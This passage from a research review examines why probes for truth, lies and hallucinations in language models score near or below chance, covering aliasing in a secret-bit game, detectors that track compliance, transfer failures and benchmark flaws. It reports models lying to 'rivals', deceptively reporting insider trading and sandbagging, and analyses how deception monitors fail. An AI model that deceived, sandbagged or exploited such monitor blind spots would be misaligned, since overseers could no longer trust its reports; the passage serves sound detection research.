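Half the statements were true, so an accuracy below 0.5 means that the classifier called more of the false statements true than of the true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones. They did not identify the feature, but it could be whether the words in a statement usually appear together, as "earth" and "orbits the sun" do with or without a "not". A classifier that ignored negation entirely would have an accuracy of about 0.18 on the negated facts,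 so the real one seems to have relied only partly on such a feature.

Later work counts against another possible explanation of these results, that the model does not represent the truth of negated statements. According to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

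### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu studied the same problem in a game where every possible label is known. The prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe cannot learn the answer from the letter alone.

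| | Ally, bit 0 | Ally, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the two rows are identical. A researcher who fits a "truth probe" on these trials uses exactly the same examples and labels as one who fits a "prescribed-answer probe", and gets the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or validating on them would not resolve it, because no ally trial distinguishes the two labels.

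On rival trials the labels are complements, so every positive for one label is a negative for the other. Take any pair of rival trials with different bits. If the probe gives the higher score to the trial with bit 1, the pair earns 1 point when the label is the true bit and 0 when it is the prescribed answer. If it gives the lower score to that trial, the points swap, and a tie earns half a point either way. Each pair thus contributes exactly 1 point across the two counts, and

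AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

This equation follows from the labels, so it holds for any scores. Jayabahu confirmed it in 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but that only checks the code. The equation helps in interpreting results, because a truth AUROC of 0.1 and a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9 describe the same result.

Jayabahu's main example was a version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, that answered every rival trial falsely. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training seeds. A linear probe could still read the truth from the same activations. When fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000, so the ally-fitted probe's low score does not show that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

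The second probe can't have succeeded just by using the prescribed answer and the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer on ally trials and is the opposite on rival trials, so a rule based on those two features would have to flip the sign of the prescribed answer depending on the role, which a linear rule can't do.

Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow on new data. Jayabahu compared the two fitting methods in ten configurations from four model families. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all ten. The ally-fitted probe scored between 0.000 and 0.165 in eight, but 0.82 and 0.97 in the other two, where the model gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In the inverted configurations that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, the ally-fitted probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers and inverted only at later ones. This is likely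 because activations nearer the output increasingly reflect the answer the model is about to give.

The evidence has several limits, most of which Jayabahu acknowledges. It comes from one artificial game with one-letter answers. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, and no comparison used equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the bit was readable, but not how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

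Jayabahu tested this last possibility with prompts that give two quantities and a rule from which the model must infer the bit. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, but it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the near-zero scores did not recur. In a repeat of the test, the ally-fitted probe's lowest score was 0.37, and the model answered only 73 percent of ally trials correctly. These results also do not prove that aliasing caused the failures in other papers, which Jayabahu did not try to reproduce.

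### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or versions of a model often fit a new probe for each one. If the score falls, either the model's representation or the probe may have changed. Jayabahu separated these possibilities using one unchanged model, Llama-3.1-8B, with fifteen system prompts. One method refitted an ally-trial probe for each prompt. The other fitted a probe once, on a reference prompt, and applied this frozen probe to the other fourteen.

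On rival trials, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest on a prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, even though both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The activations were the same, so the probes alone account for the difference.

The refitted scores were also largely unrelated to the model's behavior. Under two of the prompts, the model answered 80 percent of rival trials falsely, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other. A researcher who saw only those two scores might think that one prompt had made the model conceal the truth.

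Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu applied a frozen probe from the stated-bit task to the inferred-bit task, its score fell to 0.282 in one Gemma model, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the old rule still works, while a refitted one tests whether any rule can be found in the new activations.

### Lie detectors that follow compliance

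Results from an artificial game don't show whether published detectors have the same fault. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes from earlier work for it in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. Fifteen roles with about 100 questions each yielded 8,916 responses.

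In these data the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a role prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The team therefore built a second version that places both answers after the role prompt. They also built a compliance test, in which the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer obeys it. For example, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are the results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where a higher AUROC means that true answers score as more truthful:

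| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same role prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
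| The team's own training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes, counting an adapted version of one, scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance test. The ninth scored 0.96 on that test but was inverted on the original prompts, where it scored 0.20. A truth probe that tracked obedience to instructions would produce this pattern, because truthful answers in its training data usually also obey the instructions.

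von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, with one added ingredient. In a third of the examples, the system prompt orders the wrong answer, so that obeying it means stating a falsehood. The perfect score on the compliance test is no surprise, since they designed the training data to remove that very confusion. The 0.98 on role-play is better evidence, because the probe's training contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

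Compliance can't explain all the results. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.03, still scored 0.90 when both answers came after the role prompt, although the true answer disobeys the role there too. With the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, but scored 0.17 when both answers came after the role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading features probably have yet to be found.

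### How to read a score below 0.5

A reliably inverted detector's scores contain information about the label. Jayabahu's probe, with an AUROC of 0.006, separates the rival trials as well as one at 0.994 would. This rules out the strong missing-signal claim for those data, but it doesn't identify the feature behind the scores. The transfer scores near 0.31 in the study PARALLAX are also below chance and need the same caution. A single score of 0.45 on a small test is weaker evidence of a signal, because a useless detector could easily produce it.

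A mixture of upright and inverted cases can produce an AUROC of exactly 0.5 even when the probe makes no random errors. Suppose a probe follows the prescribed answer perfectly, and a test pools equally many ally and rival trials, with each bit equally common. A quarter of the positive-negative pairs join two ally trials, and each counts as 1. Another quarter join two rival trials, and each counts as 0. The remaining half join an ally trial with a rival trial, and each counts as 0.5 because the two scores tie. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5.

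Averaging over separate tests can hide inversion in the same way. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes on three deception datasets in four sizes of Gemma 3 and tested each probe on the other two datasets. The 24 transfer scores range from 0.15 to 0.87, and 11 are below 0.5, but their average is 0.52, which looks like chance performance throughout. When tested on statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, the probe fitted on role-play scored 0.85 with the 4-billion-parameter model but 0.22 with the 27-billion-parameter model.

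Kumar's exact averages are somewhat uncertain, because a second analysis in the paper reports mean transfer scores of 0.71 and 0.60 for the two largest models, while the individual scores average 0.58 and 0.42. The spread is wide whichever averages are right.

### Features that transfer better

If detectors rely on the wrong feature, it should be possible to improve transfer by changing what they learn from. Three recent studies tried this in different ways. Such a fix is most convincing when its designers knew nothing about the target data, because the next shift is unknown in real use.

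Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, changed the features. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, many of which may encode the topic or task. They replaced it with three numbers per token, which they call internal variance. Two describe how much the token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. One of these measures overall spread, by the logarithm of a covariance determinant. The other measures spread in direction and is

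c = 1 − ‖ average of the hidden states over the layers, each scaled to length 1 ‖,

which is 0 if the state points the same way at every layer. The third number is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A small transformer then reads the sequence of these numbers and learns to predict whether the answer is wrong.

They fitted detectors for Ministral-8B on one dataset and tested them on others. The average AUROC on new datasets was 0.606 with internal variance and 0.494 with hidden states. On familiar datasets the two were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.71, so the difference arose in transfer. Combining internal variance with hidden states lowered the transfer score to 0.587. In the table below, the transfer columns come from subtracting the published average drops from the published scores on familiar data. (The figures agree only if the hidden-state detector used the ten leading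 principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and not the full vectors.)

| Test dataset | Hidden states, fitted on it | Hidden states, fitted elsewhere | Internal variance, fitted on it | Internal variance, fitted elsewhere | Entropy alone, no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SciQ | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
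| MedMCQA | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| MGSM | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| MATH | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| MMLU | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The hidden-state average of 0.49 combines three targets below 0.5 and four above. The internal-variance detector scored above 0.5 on all seven without using examples from the target dataset. But entropy alone, which needs no training, averaged 0.64 in Srey and colleagues' results. It beat the transferred detector on four targets and nearly tied with it on the other three. Entropy is also one of the three internal-variance features, so it may account for much of the improved transfer. Using internal variance reduced the harm done by fitting on the wrong dataset, but a user facing unfamiliar questions would have done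 at least as well using entropy with no fitting.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the hidden states but restricted the directions that a probe could use. They fitted the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for role-play scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie. The target tasks included detecting whether the model, acting as a trader, honestly reported its use of insider information, and whether it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The ordinary probe scored 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

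Probes trained on labelled target examples scored 0.936 on the reports and 0.869 on sandbagging using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Those components therefore contained enough information, but the role-play probe had weighted them badly. Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would transfer by adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled target examples. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. With about 15 components, it scored 0.929 and 0.832 on target examples held out from the selection. This shows that a transferable rule exists, but not that anyone could find it without target labels.

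Yoo and Skapars's practical method used a language model's judgment instead of the target labels. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how useful that difference was likely to be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that scored 6 out of 10, the highest rating observed, in each of two runs. One of these distinguishes denying or deflecting from giving details. Ratings were usually lower for the components that the original probe relied on most, often because those components tracked surface cues such as an explicit "No".

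The resulting probe scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78 percent of the gap to the label-guided selection, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25 percent. On a third target the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The judge had no access to target data, but the team chose layer 15 because it had the best cross-domain scores in earlier work, so the method still used some knowledge of transfer. The experiment covers only one model and one training dataset, so the large gain on the reports may not be typical.

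Kumar improved the probes by varying their training data. The original probes learned to separate answers given under honest and deceptive instructions. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on the same kind of data, but it fell when the prompt also asked for a style such as pirate speech or slang. Across eight styles, it averaged 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar then added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested new probes on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one.

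The rise from 0.485 to 0.983 in the larger model overstates the effect of the new training data, because the layer also changed, from 27 to 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so adding them raised the score at that layer by 0.062. Most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The added styles may have contributed to that indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer during the augmented training. Either way, the near-chance result at layer 27 did not mean that the model had lost the signal.

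The augmented probes were not trained on any examples of the four test styles, but Kumar knew that the style would shift and chose the training data accordingly. Von Klinski and colleagues also knew that their probe had to separate truth from compliance. Neither result shows what would happen under a shift that nobody had anticipated.

Kumar's probes may still follow the wrong feature. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions to lie. The original probes detected these cases as easily as the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They seem to have detected the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model then lied. Adding styles does not change this, because the instruction determines the label in every style.

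## The view that the benchmark sets the score

Some researchers think that choices like Kumar's labelling rule determine most published scores. Whoever builds a test decides which data count as unfamiliar, who writes the answers and what counts as an error. On this view, these decisions largely determine the AUROC before anyone picks a detector, so a score near 0.5 reflects the test more than the detector.

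The weaker version of this view is that an AUROC means little without knowing how simple baselines score on the same data. The evidence for it is good, although the largest study supporting it has errors. The stronger version, that the choice of detector hardly matters, is easy to refute.

### Near and far shifts within one study

The simplest demonstration keeps the model and the detector fixed and changes only the unfamiliar data. In *Calibrated Adaptation*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned the 2023 model LLaMA-2 7B on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used the entropy of its predictions to tell these sentences from 20 Newsgroups posts (a far shift) and IMDB film reviews (a near shift). All five of their methods build on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Four also average the predictions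 over several versions of those weights.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups (far) | IMDB (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian prior with projection | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| The paper's own Bayesian method | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Plain LoRA's AUROC is 0.22 lower on IMDB than on the newsgroups. The best method improves on plain LoRA by only 0.14 on IMDB and 0.09 on the newsgroups. The worst method on the newsgroups, the far shift, therefore scores higher than the best method on IMDB, the near shift. The scores are averages over five seeds with standard deviations below 0.02, so the difference between the benchmarks is not noise.

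*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis from Imperial College London, has a more extreme case. Li fine-tuned IBM's Granite-3.1 3B on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. In this model, small routers send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The near shifts were two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and the far shifts were medical and law questions. Li compared the standard router with four Bayesian routers, which treat the choice of sub-network as uncertain. The AUROCs below use the entropy of the model's final prediction.

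| Router | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Four Bayesian routers | 0.60–0.62 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.80–0.84 |

Li also tried scores taken from the routers themselves, such as the variance of their raw outputs. On ARC-Easy, thirteen scores from the five routers all had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.62, so the choice of score made almost no difference. On the law questions, the same thirteen ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. A fourteenth score, a temperature that one router learned to set for each input, stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 on all four shifts, so in that case the detector determined the AUROC regardless of the data. Li attributes this to a training failure that left the temperature low for every input.

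These datasets differ in difficulty as well as subject matter. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easier and harder parts of one collection, yet the standard router scores 0.08 higher on the harder part, so entropy seems to respond partly to difficulty. When Li fine-tuned the model on each dataset separately, it answered 88 percent of ARC-Challenge correctly, 75 percent of OpenBookQA and 55 percent of the medical questions. So the near-shift questions are probably no harder for this model than the familiar ones, while the medical ones are much harder.

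Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If entropy depended only on difficulty, and ARC-Challenge is easier than OpenBookQA for this model, the AUROC on ARC-Challenge should have been below 0.5, but it was 0.69. However, ARC-Challenge may be harder for a model tuned only on OpenBookQA than those accuracies suggest.

### A fair answer to the wrong question

MNLI and SNLI are datasets of sentence pairs for the same task, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Li and colleagues, a different team from the thesis's, trained BART, a small older language model, on MNLI and used its uncertainty to try to flag SNLI examples as unfamiliar. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of MNLI examples passed as familiar. More than 95 percent of SNLI examples also passed, so the detector did no better than one that ignores its input.

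Shihab and colleagues used the same pair of datasets to study error detection. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on MNLI and used the model's uncertainty to detect its wrong answers on SNLI. This gave an AUROC of 0.71 with plain LoRA and 0.82 with their own method. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measures, but it suggests that the same kind of score can help detect a model's errors even when it can't identify which dataset an input came from. As with the sentiment classifiers on Yelp reviews, an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two datasets apart may mean that the model handles both.

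Li and colleagues give a general reason for such failures. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should estimate the probability that an input x came from a different source. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and the numerator depends on what the unfamiliar data look like. A detector built only from familiar data has no information about that. The benchmark fixes the numerator when its designers choose an OOD dataset.

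In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A detector fits a bell curve to the familiar data and flags inputs where the curve is low. With the correct curve, centered at 0, the AUROC is 0.86. Moving the center far to the left makes the curve a very poor description of the familiar data, but it raises the AUROC to 0.92, the highest possible for these two distributions, because the detector then simply flags larger values.

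Suppose the unfamiliar data in a second benchmark has mean −2 instead. The correct curve still scores 0.86, but the badly placed one, which was the best detector on the first benchmark, is now strongly inverted, with a score of 0.08. Its designers could not have predicted this from the familiar data.

The team's experiments, most of which used images, show two ways the choice of data limits a detector. Sometimes the network never learns the features that the test requires. Training a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to tell cats from dogs, and Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.54. In other cases the network learns the features, but the detector weights them badly. Restricting the distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across four networks. But choosing those directions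 required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset lowered the scores on others.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to this argument and describes its contribution as complementary. It identifies a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. If nothing else changed, the misplaced class must have made up at least 64 percent of the "unfamiliar" inputs, because AUROC averages over those inputs and even a class that scored an AUROC of 0 would lower the average only in proportion to its share. Correcting the test set removes this flaw, unlike the limit Li and colleagues describe, which no detector trained only on familiar data can remove.

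The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing is weaker for large language models, because pretraining has already given them features that distinguish many sources. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps, although it does not remove the problem. Distance methods score high on near shifts with LLaMA, so a near shift does not hold every detector close to 0.5. The 0.62 on IMDB may therefore be due as much to the use of entropy as to the dataset.

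### Twenty-two detectors on six corpora

When the task is to find wrong answers, the important choices are who wrote the answers and who labelled them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six corpora of labelled answers. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the corpora, the prompt contains a correct answer and a hallucinated one, both prepared in advance, and the model only reads them (teacher forcing). In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model wrote each answer freely and a judge labelled it afterwards.

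The study's text-only control measures how similar the hallucinated and reference answers are in wording, giving more weight to rare words. It has no access to the model. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, is a logistic regression on how the hidden states change between four upper layers. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
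|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | none | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| PRISM (another trained probe) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Variance of activations over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND (trained without correctness labels) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
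| Contradictions between ten samples | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from the way the corpora were built. Their best evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when it was rerun on answers that the model generated freely. The rerun changed the wording cues, but it also changed the positives from wrong answers written by ChatGPT to the model's own mistakes. Both are changes to the test, so the drop supports the benchmark view either way.

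The 0.98 for the text-only control is weaker evidence than it looks. The published formula takes the hallucinated answer and the reference answer to a question and returns one number for the pair, so it cannot rank one answer against the other. Presumably the control compares each answer with the reference, in which case a correct answer that is itself the reference always gets a perfect similarity. The 0.98 would then show that answers can be classified by comparing them with the reference, which a detector does not have. SAPLMA's 0.54 on the same corpus also fits poorly with the idea that the wording reveals the label to any probe. One difference is that DRIFT averages the hidden states over the whole answer while SAPLMA reads only the last token, and an average may retain more about wording.

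The study's main positive result came on HaluBench, where DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and each averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. A variant of DRIFT that simply joins the hidden states from several layers did equally well. All three probes scored higher on HaluBench than on TruthfulQA for all twelve models, and their averages were 0.17 to 0.21 higher. Switching between probes changed the average by at most 0.05. However, the detector that looks for contradictions between samples averaged only 0.56 on HaluBench, 0.32 below the probes. This gap contradicts the strong version of the benchmark view, which holds that the choice of detector hardly matters.

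### Where the claims and the tables disagree

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none significantly exceeded chance, but their main results include 0.78 for the variance of activations and 0.39 for PRISM. With about 100 test answers, useless detectors could easily score from 0.43 to 0.57, but 0.78 is far outside the range expected from chance. The claim may hold if the 0.78 is a typing error, but otherwise RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark that they describe. They also contradict the claim elsewhere by calling a method that scored 0.57 the only label-free one to exceed chance on RAGTruth.

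The claims about HaluBench have similar problems:

- The paper puts the text-only control at about 0.50 on the freely generated corpora. The only value in the main results is 0.77, on HaluBench, so DRIFT's lead over the control there is 0.14, not 0.41.
- It describes five established detectors as near chance on HaluBench, with scores of 0.49 to 0.62. In the main results, three of them score 0.67, one scores 0.62 and one scores 0.31, which is inverted.

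The paper counts a score as an artifact of the benchmark if it is within 0.05 of the control's score. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.73 on TruthfulQA both meet this condition, but the paper marks neither as an artifact and lists the 0.96 as the best artifact-free score. The paper also says that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, although the direct before-and-after comparison gives 0.34. The 0.43 matches a combined detector's advantage over DRIFT on MedHallu, but that comparison is between two detectors on the same data and doesn't isolate the effect of teacher forcing.

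Some of DRIFT's scores also vary between tables. Its HaluEval score is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in the checks on high scores and 0.64 in the transfer results. The corresponding MedHallu scores are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40. Different data splits or settings may explain this, but differences this large make any single score from the study uncertain. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is still useful as a direct comparison, though it would be much smaller if the starting score were really 0.64.

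The near-chance scores on RAGTruth also depend on which part of the corpus a study uses. SAPLMA scored 0.46 there for Hussain and Kantarcioglu but 0.75 for Dubanowska and colleagues. The *PARALLAX* sample consists of 500 answers, which the paper describes as news and question answering, so it probably lacks the data-to-text answers that let a naive task-type rule reach 0.71. RAGTruth's annotators also labelled answers by six earlier models, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably processing other models' mistakes, which its activations might not reveal. The smaller number of training examples may also have contributed to the gap between the two scores.

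### Transfer between the six corpora

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also fitted DRIFT on each corpus and tested it on all six. In this table, the rows are training corpora and the columns are test corpora.

| Fitted on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.64** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| MedHallu | 0.49 | **0.40** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
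| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Legal | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | **0.44** | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | **0.80** |

The 30 transfer scores average 0.50, and 21 of them are between 0.45 and 0.55. They do not support Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusion that probes transfer well between corpora of the same kind and fail between teacher-forced and freely generated ones. Their example of good transfer, 0.73 from HaluEval to HaluBench, goes from a teacher-forced corpus to a freely generated one. Transfer scores average 0.52 between two teacher-forced corpora and 0.50 between corpora of different kinds. Transfer between the two freely generated corpora scores 0.52 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

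The test corpus makes a much clearer difference. Transfer scores on HaluBench fall an average of 0.17 above or below 0.5, while the average distance on each of the other five corpora is at most 0.05. HaluBench seems to contain some strong, easily detected difference between its positives and negatives. Probes trained on other corpora happen to rank examples with or against this difference, which gives scores like 0.73 or 0.31. On MedHallu, Legal and RAGTruth, even probes fitted on the same corpus score 0.48 or less in this table, so a transferred probe had little to detect. A low transfer score there is therefore weak evidence that the original probe had learned the wrong feature.

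### Random errors in the labels

Researchers test a detector of wrong answers against labels marking each answer right or wrong, and some of those labels are mistaken. The labels often come from another language model, as they did for Dubanowska and colleagues' SQuAD answers and for HaluBench. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull the AUROC toward 0.5 by an amount that is easy to calculate.

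Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels, α the share of cases labelled positive that are really negative, and β the share of cases labelled negative that are really positive. A pair in which both labels are right earns A on average, and a pair in which both are wrong earns 1 − A. If only one label is wrong, the pair compares two cases of the same true class and earns 0.5. Averaging over all pairs gives

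measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5).

Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones, a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90, and the judge mislabels 15 percent of each group at random. The judge then labels 290 answers wrong, of which 120 are really right, so α is 0.41. Of the 710 it labels right, 30 are really wrong, so β is 0.04. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.72.

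The loss depends on how common wrong answers are, even though AUROC with perfect labels does not. With the same judge and the same detector, the measured AUROC is 0.78 if half the answers are wrong and 0.59 if only 5 percent are. At 5 percent, most of the answers that the judge labels wrong are actually right. A detector that works equally well on a new dataset can therefore seem to lose most of its signal there if the model is rarely wrong.

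Random label errors cannot explain every near-chance score. In the study by Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic regression fitted on SQuAD scored 0.69 against the judge's labels. A true AUROC cannot exceed 1, so 1 − α − β must be at least 0.38. The classifier transferred from RAGTruth scored 0.51 against labels from the same judge, which corresponds to a true AUROC of at most about 0.53. The labels were therefore accurate enough to show whether the classifier had learned a transferable rule. The same reasoning applies whenever at least one detector scores well on the new data.

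### Answer length

Grading errors that depend on a property of the answer can move an AUROC in either direction. Length is a likely example, because it can affect both the labels and the scores. A grader that measures word overlap with a reference answer penalizes long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the six words matches. The overlap measure F1 combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. Here it is 0.29, so a grader that requires 0.3 would mark this correct answer wrong.

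Many uncertainty scores also depend on the length of the answer. The total probability of an answer shrinks with every added token, so longer answers look less certain unless the score corrects for length. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, removes this direct effect, but the average can still differ between short and long answers.

A detector that flags every long answer and uses no other information has a true AUROC of 0.5 on a test with 100 short and 100 long answers, where half of each group is wrong. If the grader marks half of the correct long answers wrong, 75 of the 125 answers labelled wrong are long, and 50 of the 75 labelled right are short. The measured AUROC is then (0.60 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.63. If the grader instead marks half of the wrong long answers right, the measured AUROC is 0.37. A researcher who moved the detector from the first grader's dataset to the second's would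 see it become inverted, although it could not find errors in either.

In *PARALLAX*, a classifier may have detected wrong answers by their length. The average token log-probability scored 0.49 on HaluEval and 0.48 on MedHallu, while a classifier trained on several statistics of the same log-probabilities, including their minimum and variance, scored 0.87 on both. The minimum tends to be lower in longer answers because they contain more tokens. If the prepared wrong answers are usually longer than the correct ones, the classifier could have detected them by length alone. The same classifier scored 0.52 on RAGTruth, where nobody had prepared wrong answers to match right ones and the model may have written its own answers.

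## The view that the test set is too small to tell

A score near 0.5 may be inaccurate, although the explanations so far all treat it as accurate. An AUROC is computed from a limited number of test cases, and another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different value. A detector's true AUROC is the value it would reach with unlimited test cases. On tests with 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 scores 0.54 or less about one time in seven, and a useless detector scores 0.56 or more about as often.

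On this view, many published near-chance scores are compatible with either no signal or a weak one, so it is too early to ask why the signal is missing. The view concerns only test-set error, the uncertainty from having a finite number of test examples. Variation between random seeds adds further uncertainty. Readers can check the argument with a simple calculation if they know how many positives and negatives a test contained.

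### The range of a useless detector

Statisticians have known since Mann and Whitney's work in 1947 how much the number of correctly ordered pairs varies from one sample to the next. Mollan, Trumble and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Power of the Rank-Sum Test for a Continuous Variable*, give its variance as n₁n₀(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/12 for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives whose scores come from the same distribution. Dividing by the square of the number of pairs, n₁n₀, gives the variance of AUROC. Its square root is the standard error under pure guessing:

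SE = √[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) ].

The parts are easier to understand if the variance is split into three terms:

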